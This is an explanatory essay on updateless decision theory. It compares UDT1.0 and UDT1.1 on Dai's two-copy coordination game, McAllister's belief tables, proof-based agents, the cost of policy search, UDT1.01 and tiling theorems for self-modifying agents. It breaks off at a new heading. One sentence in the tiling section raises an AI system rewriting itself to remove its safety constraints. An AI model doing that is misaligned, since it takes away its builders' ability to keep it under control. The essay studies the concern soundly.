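Nesov, Dai and McAllister argued about this in the comments under McAllister's post *UDT agents as deontologists*. Nesov suggested that each copy could choose only its own action and treat the other copy as part of its environment. It wouldn't need to choose a whole policy, because its reasoning about the environment would cover what the other copy does. Dai replied that he had taken this approach in UDT1.0, until he found the game with two copies.

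Nesov thought Dai was wrong to assume symmetry and leave out probabilities in that game. Dai had argued that if returning A on input 1 implies B on input 2, then returning B on input 1 implies A on input 2. But the algorithm is deterministic, so it has only one possible output on input 1. If that output is A, then "the algorithm returns B on input 1" is false, and in logic a false statement implies anything, so the second implication doesn't have to mirror the first.

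Dai answered that something in the algorithm would then have to treat the two cases differently, and he couldn't see anything in UDT1.0 that did. Nesov said that the inputs were different. The agent's probabilities depend on what it manages to prove with limited resources, so details of the implementation could make them uneven.

This reply doesn't go far enough, because the game has two symmetries. Swapping the copies leaves the payoffs unchanged, and so does swapping the options. The numbers 1 and 2 break only the first symmetry. If a copy's beliefs treat A and B alike, it assigns them equal expected utility, however well it can tell the copies apart.

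The agent must also think each copy is more likely to choose one option than the other, in a pattern that leads the copies to choose differently. Suppose it treats the two choices as independent and gives each copy a 51% chance of choosing A, perhaps because A comes first. Copy 1 then values B at $20 × 0.51 = $10.20 and A at $9.80, so it chooses B. Copy 2 makes the same calculation and also chooses B, so they get nothing. They would have won if the agent had given copy 1 a 51% chance of choosing A and copy 2 a 51% chance of choosing B. If accidents of implementation determine these small biases, there is no reason to expect the winning pattern more often than the losing one.

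### McAllister's table

McAllister thought Nesov was right that UDT1.0 could handle the game, and tried to prove it by writing down a mathematical intuition that wins. For each input and each output the agent might return, McAllister's table gives one history with certainty:

| Input | Supposed output | Predicted history | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B | $20 |
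| 1 | B | Both choose B | $0 |
| 2 | A | Both choose A | $0 |
| 2 | B | Copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B | $20 |

A UDT1.0 agent with these beliefs returns A on input 1 and B on input 2, and the copies get their $20. McAllister added that the beliefs make sense. If someone forced copy 1 to return B and changed nothing else, copy 2 would still return B, and the copies would get nothing, just as copy 1 expects.

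There is no correlation in this table, though. Copy 1 expects copy 2 to choose B, and copy 2 expects copy 1 to choose A, whichever option each considers for itself. The agent wins because each copy already knows what the other will do.

Nesov called this cheating because, in his view, McAllister had picked the winning policy first and then built it into the mathematical intuition without explaining how it got there. McAllister replied that he was only giving an existence proof, since Dai hadn't explained where the mathematical intuition comes from either. Nesov pointed out that the same method could "prove" that a UDT1.0 agent makes the worst possible choice. For example, if each copy is certain that the other will choose A, both choose B and get nothing.

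McAllister's answer fits the view of UDT in *UDT agents as deontologists*, which considers someone building an agent. A builder who will receive whatever utility the agent's actions bring can do no better than build a UDT agent, using the probabilities the builder has at the time. The finished agent then acts on a fixed function that evaluates its acts, and McAllister suggested thinking of that function as the agent's standard of right and wrong. One reader objected that we could describe any possible agent this way. Nesov's objection to the table is similar, because a mathematical intuition we can fill in freely is compatible with any behaviour.

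McAllister then looked for conditions that would single out the winning tables without assuming in advance which policies win. He proposed three:

- **Certainty:** for each input and supposed output, the agent is certain which history would follow.
- **Accuracy:** the agent gets the utility it expects from the output it returns.
- **Counterfactual accuracy:** if someone changed the algorithm's output on one input and left its other outputs alone, the resulting history would be the one the agent expected.

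The first condition leaves 16 possible tables, because two histories are compatible with each of the four suppositions. McAllister went through the cases and found that only two tables also meet the other conditions. One is the table above and the other has copy 1 choosing B and copy 2 choosing A, so the copies win in both.

A shorter argument gives the same result. Together, the conditions require each copy to predict the other's actual output and hold it fixed while comparing its own options. If copy 2 were going to choose A, copy 1 would predict this and choose B, so a table in which both choose A can't be accurate, and neither can one in which both choose B. Leaving ties aside, the tables that meet the conditions are the ones that describe locally optimal policies. In Dai's game, every locally optimal policy is also globally optimal, so McAllister's conditions are enough.

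The three conditions aren't enough in the coin game. An agent that is certain it would choose $10 on the other side of the coin also chooses $10 on this side, because it correctly believes that choosing $20 would get it nothing. Its beliefs meet all three conditions, but it still gets half of what it could have had.

McAllister also doubted that the conditions would work in general, but for a different reason: he said he wouldn't be surprised by a game in which counterfactual accuracy ruled out every winning agent. That shouldn't happen if the imagined change in output applies wherever the algorithm runs on the given input, including inside a predictor. A globally optimal policy is also locally optimal, so a table describing it satisfies counterfactual accuracy unless a tie-breaker excludes it.

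### Can the beliefs be fitted to one game?

Two tables passed McAllister's test for Dai's game. Nesov asked which one the agent would actually have, and why it shouldn't be uncertain between them if neither is better. McAllister replied that a builder could choose between them by alphabetical order, much as UDT1.1 breaks ties between policies.

Nesov's main objection was that a builder can't choose the agent's beliefs for a particular game. The builder chooses the mathematical intuition, a general algorithm that takes a description of the world and a supposed output and estimates how plausible each history is. The probabilities it produces may change if it has more time to compute. To be certain that copy 2 will choose B, the agent would have to deduce this from the description of the game, and Nesov didn't see how it could. He thought the agent should be uncertain, though it might know enough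 to lean one way, "perhaps enough to decide the coordination problem".

McAllister restated the objection and seems to have largely accepted it. He said the nature of mathematical reasoning would determine what the agent should believe, given a game and an amount of computation. Unless he could explain why those beliefs would be certain in Dai's game, he hadn't made progress on the question that interested them. Nesov more or less agreed. He didn't think there had to be a single ideal mathematical intuition, but he thought the criteria for choosing one shouldn't depend on the game.

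McAllister's example shows that Dai's definition of UDT1.0 permits agents that win his game, so it is too strong to say that no UDT1.0 agent can win it. But Nesov was right that this is a weak defence. An agent could win by happening to have the right beliefs, but UDT1.0 needs a general way of arriving at beliefs that coordinate its actions, and nobody in the discussion had one. Also, a builder who chooses between McAllister's two tables is in effect comparing two policies for both copies at once, which is the comparison that UDT1.0 leaves out.

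Nesov didn't have a general method either. He said it was clear how an agent could control both copies before they received their numbers, but "far from clear" how a copy that had received one number could control a copy that had received the other. He still expected there to be a solution using only local decisions, because two agents with nothing in common can face the same coordination problem, and he thought that problem should be solvable too.

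Dai wanted to know whether McAllister's approach would extend to agents with different preferences. In his example, two agents each choose C or D. If they choose the same option, both get 0. Otherwise the one who chooses D gets 5 and the other gets 4. Dai was looking for reasoning that would get a good result both here and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0.

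McAllister's conditions permit both of the good outcomes in the first game, but they don't determine which agent should get the 5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the two agents count as having separate outputs, the conditions permit only mutual defection, because each agent holds the other's choice fixed. Logical correlation was supposed to help agents avoid this outcome.

Functional decision theory has the same gap. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 critique, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares ask an agent to suppose something mathematically impossible, that a function returns a different output from the one it actually returns. They don't explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under that supposition, and list this as the main open question for their theory. The critique suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the *kind of agent* who chooses a certain option,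 which is an ordinary possibility.

That would avoid the impossible supposition, but it wouldn't coordinate Dai's copies. Some possible agents who choose A on input 1 also choose A on input 2, and others choose B. The agent would still need to know how likely it is to be one kind or the other.

### Acting on beliefs and acting on proofs

People who disagree about what UDT1.0 can do are sometimes talking about different agents. One kind has probabilistic beliefs about its other instances, however it came by them, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. The other kind looks for proofs of statements of the form "if every instance with my input takes this action, the utility will be exactly this much", and takes the action with the highest utility it can prove.

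*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* favors proofs because they separate what we know about a theory from what we hope it would do. The proof-based agent does well if the payoff depends on only one output. In Counterfactual Mugging with a perfect predictor, for instance, it can prove the value of paying and of refusing.

With two outputs, it runs into a problem. Copy 2 runs deterministic code, so there is a fact about what it will return, and copy 1 might try to prove that fact first. The obvious way is to run copy 2's computation. But copy 2 is searching for proofs about copy 1, and its search is just as long as copy 1's, so copy 1 can't complete copy 2's search as a small part of its own.

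Proving its own output in advance would not help copy 1 either. If it could prove that it returns A, it could also prove "if I return B, we get a million dollars", because a false statement implies anything. It could prove "if I return B, we lose a million dollars" in the same way, so neither proof would help it choose between A and B.

The same author gave two games to show the limits of UDT1.0, and the two kinds of agent behave differently in both. The first is the one in which an experimenter tells Alice and Bob which button to press, and each gets $500 if both obey or $100 if only one does. To see what UDT1.0 compares, suppose the experimenter tosses a separate coin for each instruction, and the instruction is the agent's whole input. The policies are worth, to each person:

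- Obey both instructions: $500
- Obey only one of them: ¼ × $500 + ½ × $100 + ¼ × $0 = $175
- Obey neither: $0

Suppose the agent hears "press 1". Let q be the probability that it would also obey "press 2" if it obeys now, and s the probability that it would obey "press 2" if it disobeys now. Obeying is then worth 175 + 325q dollars and disobeying is worth 175s dollars. Since s is at most 1, obeying is never worse.

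Another participant in the discussion thought that an agent should obey unless it believed that obeying made the other person less likely to obey. But even then, the two options tie only if the agent is certain that it would disobey "press 2" if it obeys now, and obey "press 2" if it disobeys now. With any other beliefs it obeys, so an agent that uses probabilities has no difficulty with this game.

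The proof-based agent gets stuck because obeying "press 1" could be worth $175 or $500, depending on what it does when it hears "press 2", and it can't prove which. The problem seems to come from requiring an exact figure. The agent could prove that obeying is worth at least $175 and that disobeying might be worth nothing. If it took the action with the highest guaranteed minimum, it would obey.

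The two-sided version of Counterfactual Mugging causes the same difficulty, even though the game is separable and any sensible beliefs lead to the right answer. Paying on heads is worth $45 or $90 on average, depending on what the agent does on tails, so the agent again has no exact figure to prove. Guaranteed minimums solve this game as well, since paying is worth at least $45 and refusing might be worth nothing.

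The author's second game is the unequal version of Dai's, with prizes of $30 and $20, and UDT1.0's failure is harder to fix here. Choosing A on input 1 leads to $30 or nothing, and choosing B leads to $20 or nothing. Neither option guarantees more than $0, so the proof-based agent has no reason to prefer A even if it compares minimum payoffs. It would win if it compared maximum payoffs, because $30 is more than $20. But finding each maximum requires finding the best policy that includes that option, which already involves comparing policies.

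An agent that uses probabilities can win this game without knowing anything in particular about its copy. If each copy thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option, copy 1 prefers A, copy 2 prefers B, and they get the $30.

Other beliefs lead to worse results, as in the coin game, which is the same game with different prizes and with copy 2's options renamed. If the copies treat their choices as independent and each thinks the other is less than 40% likely to choose the option needed for the $30, they get $20. If only copy 1 is that pessimistic, both choose B and get nothing.

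| Game | Agent that uses probabilities | Agent that needs exact proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Mugging, perfect predictor | Pays | Pays |
| Two-sided mugging | Pays both times, unless its beliefs produce a tie | Finds no proof |
| Alice and Bob's instructions | Obeys, unless its beliefs produce a tie | Finds no proof |
| Dai's game with $30 and $20 | Can get $30, $20 or nothing | Finds no proof |
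| Coin game | Can get $20, $10 or nothing | Finds no proof |
| Dai's original game | Ties if its beliefs treat A and B alike | Finds no proof |

So UDT1.0 fails in the two-sided mugging and in Alice and Bob's game only if the agent needs exact proofs. Probabilities can also rescue UDT1.0 in the unequal version of Dai's game and in the coin game, but only if the agent happens to have suitable ones. In Dai's original game, the agent needs beliefs that favour a different option for each copy, and nothing in the game justifies those beliefs.

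This also explains a dispute in the same discussion about what UDT1.1 adds. The author held that it lets agents reach equilibria that UDT1.0 can't, which is true of agents that need proofs. The other participant held that it helps agents select a good equilibrium, which is closer to what an agent that uses probabilities needs. That participant thought UDT1.0 lacks a mechanism that would systematically lead it to believe in the right correlations.

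## What does choosing a whole policy fix, and what does it cost?

UDT1.1 can coordinate an agent's instances without any beliefs about what the other instances will do, because each option it considers specifies the agent's output on every input. In McAllister's formal version, this is a small change from UDT1.0. The mathematical intuition takes a map from inputs to outputs instead of one input and one output, so its estimates don't depend on which input the agent received.

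In Dai's game, a copy that receives the number 1 does the following:

1. It sets its number aside without using it.
2. It works out what the two copies would get in total under each of the four maps. "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" are worth $20. "A on both" and "B on both" are worth nothing.
3. Two maps tie, so it applies a fixed rule. For example, it could write the tied maps as AB and BA and take the first in alphabetical order, which is AB.
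4. It looks at its number, finds the entry for 1 and returns A.

Copy 2 does the same until the last step, when it finds the entry for 2 and returns B. Each copy gets $10. McAllister notes that an agent that remembers which map it chose never has to calculate expected utilities again.

The tie-breaker can't depend on the copy's number. If the rule were "take the map that gives me A", copy 1 would take AB and copy 2 would take BA, so both would return A and get nothing. Separate coin tosses also work poorly, because the copies would choose different maps half the time and average $5 each.

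Rounding errors could cause the same trouble. Suppose AB is worth one cent more than BA, but each copy's estimates are off by a few cents. One copy might then choose AB and the other BA. *Buridan's ass in coordination games* describes a coordination game that players can solve with shared randomness but not with independent randomness. The proof assumes only that each player's policy changes continuously with the payoff.

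A version with dollar amounts shows why continuity matters. Two players each press X or Y. They get $10 each if both press X, v dollars each if both press Y, and nothing if they differ. They should both press X when v is small and Y when it is large. If player 1's probability of pressing Y rises continuously from 0 to 1 as v increases, it is one half for some v. At that value, the players match half the time whatever player 2 does, so each gets on average at most half of the larger prize.

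Suppose instead that both players use the same random cutoff between $9 and $11, and press Y if their estimate of v is above it. They then press different buttons only if the cutoff falls between their estimates, which has at most a 0.5% chance of happening if the estimates are a cent apart. Copies that run the same code on the same prior for the same length of time don't need this method, because their estimates are identical.

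### Choosing for an input the agent didn't receive

One reader of Dai's post objected that a copy that has seen a 1 can choose only what to return on 1. Another commenter suggested imagining that the agent stores its input unread, chooses a map from inputs to outputs, and only then reads the input. The agent's program works this way, so the agent isn't forcing itself to keep an earlier promise.

The first reader asked what happens if reading the number changes what the agent wants. In his example, copy 1 will be destroyed if the copies choose the same letter, and copy 2 will be destroyed if they choose different letters. He said he would choose randomly so that his other copy couldn't take advantage of him. An agent that cares equally about both copies has no reason to do this, because every map destroys exactly one copy, so all four maps are equally good. But the copies become opponents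 if each starts to care only about itself once it reads its number.

The other commenter thought that an agent expecting such a change had even more reason to choose its map first. The two eventually agreed that "input" should mean only information the agent hasn't processed yet. Anything it has already processed is in effect part of its code, and may have changed its probabilities or its preferences. So UDT1.1 coordinates the copies only if they still share a prior and a utility function when they choose the map.

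### Different programs, different aims

Dai called the repair straightforward when every agent has the same source code and preferences. Without the same code, agents that want the same outcome can still fail to reach it. Suppose player 2 in Dai's game runs a different program, which breaks ties in reverse alphabetical order. Player 1 chooses AB and player 2 chooses BA, so both return A and get nothing. Unequal prizes of $30 and $20 would remove the tie, but player 1 would still need a reason to expect player 2 to follow the $30 plan, because player 1's map covers only the outputs of its own program.

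Players with different preferences are harder to coordinate. In Dai's game with options C and D, the players have to choose differently, and whoever chooses D gets the larger prize of 5. If each player picks its favorite joint plan and does its part, both choose D and get nothing. An alphabetical tie-breaker doesn't help, because neither player sees a tie. They have to settle who gets the 5, and UDT1.1 has no method for bargaining.

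### Copies with nothing to tell them apart

UDT1.1 also can't make a difference when the copies receive identical inputs. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* shows how much then depends on the description of the game. A superrational player expects anyone who reasons exactly as it does to make the same choice. Suppose such a player and an exact copy each call heads or tails:

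- In the correlation game, each gets 1 unit of utility if they make the same call. They always do, so they win.
- In the anti-correlation game, each gets 1 unit if their calls differ. They can average half a unit by tossing independent coins, but they get nothing if their random number generators also produce identical results.

In classical game theory these are the same game, because swapping "heads" and "tails" for one player turns one into the other. The post counts this against the hope that superrationality would give a neater game theory, since changing the labels doesn't matter to a classical player. One critic saw no puzzle, because exact copies can only make matching calls, which score 1 in the first game and 0 in the second. UDT would assign the calls the same values.

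Both versions of UDT do equally well in these games. With one input there are only two deterministic maps, "heads" and "tails", and UDT1.0 already compares them. One reply suggested letting the players see their numbers, which turns the game into Dai's. The post's author answered that numbered players are no longer exact copies, so they needn't make the same choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma either. That's true if each player cares only about itself, but UDT1.1 copies that want the highest total would still both cooperate. With the payoffs Dai used, this gives them 6 in total, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do.

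The organiser could also help the copies without telling them anything, by reversing the wiring of copy 2's buttons so that pressing "heads" counts as tails. Both copies can then press "heads" and win the anti-correlation game. So to predict what exact copies can achieve, we need to know which physical outputs count as the same move, as well as the payoffs.

A commenter who works on distributed computing pointed out that his field treats agreement and symmetry-breaking as different problems. If two identical machines can communicate and have independent sources of randomness, each can toss a coin ten times, read the results as a number and send it to the other. The machine with the lower number takes the first role, and the other takes the second. This fails only if the numbers are equal, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. But as the post's author replied, a perfect copy would get the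 same tosses and send the same message.

Another reply compared the problem to a junction with traffic lights. Two drivers who have never met can take different actions because one sees red and the other sees green. Dai's copies can use their numbers in the same way if the agent has a policy for doing so.

### The number of policies

Choosing a whole policy is easy in Dai's game because there are only four policies. Suppose instead that an agent chooses between two actions at each of five steps and sees one of two observations between steps. There is one possible observation history at the first step, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 at the later steps. That makes 31 situations and 2³¹ policies, or about 2.1 billion. With ten steps, there are 1,023 situations and 2¹⁰²³ policies. A computer that checked a billion policies a second would take about two seconds for five steps and over 10²⁹¹ years for ten.

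By contrast, a UDT1.0 agent compares two actions at each of the ten steps it actually goes through, for a total of 20 options.

The LessWrong writer who proposed locally affine environments argued that no general method can avoid UDT1.1's long search over policies. For any policy, there could be an environment that gives a good outcome to agents that follow it exactly and a terrible outcome to all others. An agent that could only test policies one at a time would need to try about half of them on average to find the right one. Some problems can be much easier, such as those where the payoffs from different situations add up, but the complexity results for forgetful players show that even short games can be hard.

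Describing the environment can also take a lot of numbers. If the chance of each observation can depend on the whole policy in any way, the agent needs separate numbers for every policy. In a locally affine environment, where the chances depend linearly on the agent's action probabilities, about four million numbers are enough for the ten-step problem. The writer suggested that the agent could instead estimate only how its actions affect expected utility, without working out every way they do so. This would take roughly 2,000 numbers.

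### Improving a policy in small steps

In 2024 the same writer proposed a compromise called UDT1.01. It gives up on finding the best policy and tries to reach a good one by improving actions separately. The basic method is:

1. Estimate the current policy, meaning the probability of each action in each situation.
2. For the present situation, estimate how much prior expected utility would change if the agent took each action slightly more often and left the rest of its policy alone.
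3. Shift towards the action with the largest gain, update the estimate of the policy, and repeat.

In the coin game, let x be the probability that the agent chooses $20 on heads and y the probability that it does so on tails. If the choices are independent, raising x by one percentage point changes the expected payoff by (30y − 10)/100 dollars. This is a gain if y is above one third, the same threshold as in UDT1.0. But the agent now moves a little at a time and takes its new behaviour into account, which can lead to a different result:

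| Initial chance of $20 on heads | Initial chance of $20 on tails | UDT1.0 gets | Small steps lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | $20 | $20 |
| 30% | 30% | $10 | $10 |
| 20% | 50% | $0 | $20 |
| 10% | 50% | $0 | $10 |

Sufficiently small steps lead to $20 if the two initial chances add up to more than two thirds, and to $10 if they add up to less. The agent no longer ends up with mismatched choices, but it can still get the smaller prize.

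Small steps help more in Dai's original game. Suppose the agent thinks copy 1 has a 51% chance of choosing A and copy 2 has a 50.5% chance. UDT1.0 would have both copies choose B and get nothing. With small steps, both probabilities fall towards 50% at first, but the gap between them keeps growing until copy 1 always chooses A and copy 2 always chooses B. But if the two probabilities start equal, they stay equal and settle at 50%.

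The writer also described a version that needs less computation, in which the agent calculates the gains once and takes the action with the largest gain. This relies on the agent learning to predict its own behaviour. In the Surprise Game, for example, it fights if it expects to fight less than a quarter of the time and takes the safe reward if it expects to fight more often. Accurate predictions would therefore have to stay close to one quarter, which is the best probability of fighting. The writer intended these predictions to come from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them through a kind of betting market.

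One argument for accepting a local optimum is that policies have a huge number of adjustable parts, and small steps tend to work well in such problems. Neural networks are trained in small steps too, and this works in practice even though it isn't guaranteed to find the best result. But this is weak evidence about games that predictors design. In the game with ten lights and a $1,000,000 prize, an agent that starts with a 20% chance of choosing X under each light moves towards Y and the $10.

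### Random sampling

An agent can escape some traps by occasionally accepting a change that makes things worse. Another commenter on the UDT1.01 series linked to a post on coordinating local decisions with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC methods explore possibilities through a series of random changes, each depending only on the current position.

In the game with four lights, an agent using a standard form of MCMC starts with any policy and repeatedly proposes changing one answer at random. It accepts the change if the payoff stays the same or rises. If the payoff would fall by d dollars, it accepts with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. In the long run, the share of time it spends on each policy is proportional to e^(payoff/T).

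At a lower temperature, the agent spends more of its time on the best policy but takes longer to leave a bad starting policy. At a temperature of $5, it would spend about 72% of its time on the policy that pays $20 and 10% on the one that pays $10. At $2, it would spend over 99% of its time on the $20 policy. But if it started by always pressing Y, it would accept only about one in 148 of the changes that lead away from that policy, compared with one in seven at $5.

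The agent runs this search internally before it acts, so its instances can all reach the same policy if they use the same random numbers. If Dai's two copies sampled separately, they would often end up with different winning maps and return the same letter. In a related discussion, someone who had proposed a theoretical scheme for coordinating agents said that MCMC is practical and much more efficient than that scheme, but that it requires agents to calculate what would happen under choices they don't make.

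### Planning before the agent knows much

The UDT1.01 writer also objects that a UDT1.1 agent chooses its policy when it knows least, and a faster computer wouldn't remove this objection. The agent can respond to later observations, but only in ways it chose at the start, based on what it believed then about how its actions affect the world.

The earlier example of Omega and No-mega shows how this can go wrong. No-mega pays $100 to people who would refuse to pay Omega. If the agent initially believes it has a 40% chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, refusing Omega is worth $40 on average and paying is worth $27, so it adopts a policy of refusing. If an hour's calculation then showed that its other beliefs imply a chance of only 5%, paying would be worth $42.75 and refusing $5. But the agent would still refuse, because it had already fixed its policy.

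The agent could try to plan for this by adding entries such as "if the calculation gives 5%, pay". But choosing the best of these larger tables would take further calculations, whose results it hadn't planned for either, so it can't plan for everything it will learn while planning. The writer distinguishes *plannable* observations, which the agent can prepare for, from *unplanned* ones, such as the estimates it makes while working out its plan.

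UDT1.01 therefore lets the agent use some of what it learns later. It divides the effects of an action into kinds and uses a different set of beliefs for each:

- For effects on the future, it uses the agent's current beliefs.
- For effects on the past, it uses the beliefs of the earlier self who was affected. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, this is the man in the desert who needs a lift.
- For effects on other branches, it uses the beliefs of the last self who didn't know which branch would occur. In Counterfactual Mugging, this is the agent just before the coin toss.

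The agent also corrects for mistakes that its earlier self expected it to make later. These early judgements influence the agent but don't bind it absolutely. It might keep a promise even if one person would die as a result, but break it if keeping it would do far more harm than its earlier self had expected.

The writer derived UDT1.01 by asking which algorithm for handling unplanned observations an agent should use slightly more often. Under certain assumptions, the answer was UDT1.01 in every situation, but the writer called those assumptions "concerningly strong" and couldn't get the theory to work with a logical inductor plugged directly into it. Whether an agent that could rewrite itself would keep this rule also depends on the rest of its design. Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* that a desirable property is unlikely to survive self-modification in isolation, so we usually need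 to examine the whole agent.

### When do early commitments still matter?

The writer defined an *influence measure* to quantify how much an early plan should constrain later choices. In the simplest case, the agent has two actions in each situation, each situation leads to one of two observations, and the environment is locally affine. The influence of situation s on situation t is then how much switching actions in s changes the probability of the next observation in t. An influence of 0.03 means a change of three percentage points. A signed version also shows whether the probability goes up or down.

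As a rule of thumb, the agent can compare the probability of reaching its present situation with that situation's influence on the start of the problem. If the probability is much larger, the ordinary consequences of its action matter most. If the influence is much larger, it should probably do what its earlier self would have wanted.

This rule leaves out the stakes. In Parfit's Hitchhiker with a 99% accurate driver, a man who would pay has a 0.99 chance of reaching the city, and his choice there has an influence of 0.98 on whether he gets a lift. These two numbers are almost equal, but the lift is worth a thousand times as much as the fare, so he should clearly pay.

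Influence measures are more useful for showing whether early commitments could dominate an agent's whole life. In a strong locally affine environment, where the formulas always give valid probabilities, the influences on the first observation can't add up to more than 1. If the agent starts with the action in each situation that makes this observation more likely, and then switches all its actions, the observation's probability falls by the sum of the influences. That sum can't exceed 1 because a probability can't fall by more than 1.

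This limits how often the agent should expect to find its influence on the start greater than the probability of its present situation. The expected number of such visits is the sum of those situations' probabilities. Each probability is smaller than the corresponding influence, so the sum is at most 1. The agent could still encounter these situations repeatedly through a sequence of events it considered very unlikely. The writer therefore also wanted a guarantee that, over a long enough life, the share of the agent's decisions controlled by early commitments would approach zero.

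The environment that rewards only perfect obedience can break this limit. Suppose the chance of a good start is the product of the agent's probabilities of obeying in each of 1,023 situations. If the agent always obeys, switching to disobeying in any one situation reduces that chance from 1 to 0. Each situation's influence is therefore 1, and the influences add up to 1,023. An agent whose prior gives enough weight to this environment could go on obeying forever, because no later observation could change its belief that disobeying would have ruined the start.

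## Would a UDT1.0 agent replace itself with one that chooses policies?

An agent that can rewrite its own program may not need a designer to repair it. Suppose a UDT1.0 agent expects to choose $10 in the coin game whichever way the coin lands. Before the toss, someone offers it a switch that rewrites its program so that it will choose $20 on both faces. Flipping the switch is one action in one situation, and it settles both later choices, so the agent doesn't have to guess about either of them:

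- Flip the switch: $20
- Leave it alone: $10

The agent flips the switch, and it would pay up to $10 to be able to.

A switch that turned the agent into a UDT1.1 agent would be just as attractive. In any problem, UDT1.0 values leaving its program alone at a weighted average of the values of the policies it might then follow. That average can't be higher than the value of the best policy, which UDT1.1 would follow. So by its own estimate, the agent never does worse by converting, and it strictly prefers to convert if it thinks it might otherwise follow a worse policy.

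This assumes that switching is free, that nobody rewards or punishes the agent for switching, and that the offer comes early enough. Once the coin has landed heads, the predictor may already have simulated the original program seeing tails, and rewriting the program won't change that simulation's output.

An agent that follows causal decision theory would also rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein worked out that it would become one that forever does what would have been best by causal reasoning at the moment of the change. If it rewrote itself on Monday, it would take account of predictors that examine it on Tuesday, but not of those that examined it on Sunday. A UDT1.0 agent that converts to UDT1.1 has no such cut-off, because it judges policies from its prior.

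### The tiling theorems

A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it when it can. The name comes from tiles repeating across a floor. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski uses tiling to test decision theories. A design is "no good" in some sense if an agent built to it would rewrite itself so that it no longer fits the design. He thinks most existing decision theories fail this test. His interest comes partly from AI safety, because people who build a system that would remove its own safety constraints are in effect fighting it.

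*Understanding Trust* (2025), which Demski wrote with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, contains tiling theorems for both versions of UDT. The three describe their results as "mathematical sketches". In their setting, some actions are self-modifications that force the agent to take particular actions in particular other situations. Each self-modification also has a pretend version that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, as when a robot pretends to solder its own circuits.

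The theorem for UDT1.1 assumes only that a policy's value is determined by the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is then another that produces the same behaviour without it and has the same value, so UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. In the coin game, for example, "flip the switch" and "leave the switch alone and choose $20 on both faces" are both worth $20.

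Demski and his co-authors find this unsatisfying because one calculation settles every action, so no instance has to trust another. They want results that satisfy what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust its later self without predicting exactly what that self will do. UDT1.0 is more promising here because it doesn't settle later decisions in advance.

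The paper's simplest theorem for UDT1.0 adds an assumption called Policy Coordination. It requires that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, the agent judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as the action it takes in the same situation. The agent with the switch fails this condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Leaving the switch alone and choosing $20 twice is as good a policy as flipping it, but the agent values leaving it alone at only $10. The paper calls Policy Coordination a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", since it amounts to assuming that the agent never falls into a coordination trap.

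### What the main theorem assumes

The paper's main theorem replaces Policy Coordination with conditions on how the agent reasons about itself. We can test these conditions on a game from the paper. An agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which one it pressed and that it pressed one at all, is told it is on its second turn, and presses again. Green twice pays $10, red twice pays $5, and a mismatch pays nothing. This is the coin game with prizes half as large, except that one choice comes after the other, so on its first turn the agent can rewrite how it will choose on its second.

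Suppose the agent gives itself only a 1% chance of pressing green on either turn, and treats the two presses as independent. On its first turn, its options are worth:

- Press green: 0.01 × $10 = $0.10
- Press red: 0.99 × $5 = $4.95
- Press green and rewrite the second press to green: $10

The agent strictly prefers to rewrite itself, so it must violate at least one of the theorem's five assumptions. In words, they are:

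1. Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action changes the agent's action in only one other situation, and it can't force a further self-modification.
2. Fine-Grained Fairness: forcing an action is worth the same as pretending to force it when the agent would have taken that action anyway.
3. Faith in Joint Argmax: take any two situations and find the pair of actions with the highest expected utility. Suppose the agent will take "whichever action belongs to the best pair" in one of them, without naming the action. Its best action in the other must then be worth at least as much as the best pair.
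4. Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the action UDT1.0 would choose in a situation on its own is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
5. Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will do whatever the UDT1.0 calculation picks, though it needn't know what that is.

The proof compares rewriting with the agent's best ordinary action. By Fine-Grained Fairness, rewriting is worth the same as some pair of ordinary actions, so it can't be worth more than the best pair. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can expect at least as much as the best pair is worth if it takes the right ordinary action now and the best pair's action later. By Action Coordination, UDT1.0 would choose that later action anyway. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already expects to take it, so supposing that it will doesn't change what acting now is worth. The best ordinary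 action is therefore worth at least as much as rewriting.

In the button game, Limited Self-Modification and Fine-Grained Fairness both hold. Knowledge of Decision Procedure can hold too, if the agent is certain it will press whichever button the calculation picks and thinks there is a 1% chance that the calculation picks green.

Faith in Joint Argmax also holds. The best pair is green and green, so supposing that the second press comes from the best pair means supposing it is green. Pressing green first is then worth $10, the same as the best pair. The assumption holds even though the agent thinks a green second press is very unlikely, because it concerns only what the agent would expect if the second press were green.

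Action Coordination is the assumption that fails. On the second turn alone, red is worth $4.95 and green is worth 10 cents, but the best pair of actions includes green on that turn. The assumption requires the agent to be certain that the calculation for the second turn picks green, but the agent gives this a 1% chance.

So Faith in Joint Argmax allows the beliefs that cause UDT1.0's coordination failure. It excludes a different motive for self-modification, which is doubt about one's own calculations. For example, suppose only the second press matters, so there is nothing to coordinate, and green pays $10 while red pays nothing. If the agent is only 90% sure that its calculation will pick green, it expects $9 from leaving its program alone and $10 from fixing the second press in advance, so it wants to rewrite itself.

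Demski and his co-authors consider Faith in Joint Argmax a strong assumption too. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They think it comes close to violating the Vingean principle, because the agent must know (or overestimate) the value of its later choice, even though it needn't know the choice itself.

The main theorem still covers the button game if the agent expects to press green on its second turn. Pressing green on its first turn is then already worth $10, so rewriting itself adds nothing. An earlier version of the theorem, in the paper's appendix, excludes the game whatever the agent expects, because it requires that learning one of the agent's actions never changes which action is best elsewhere. In this game, the best button to press on one turn depends on which button the agent presses on the other, since the two should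 match.

### A poor policy can also be stable

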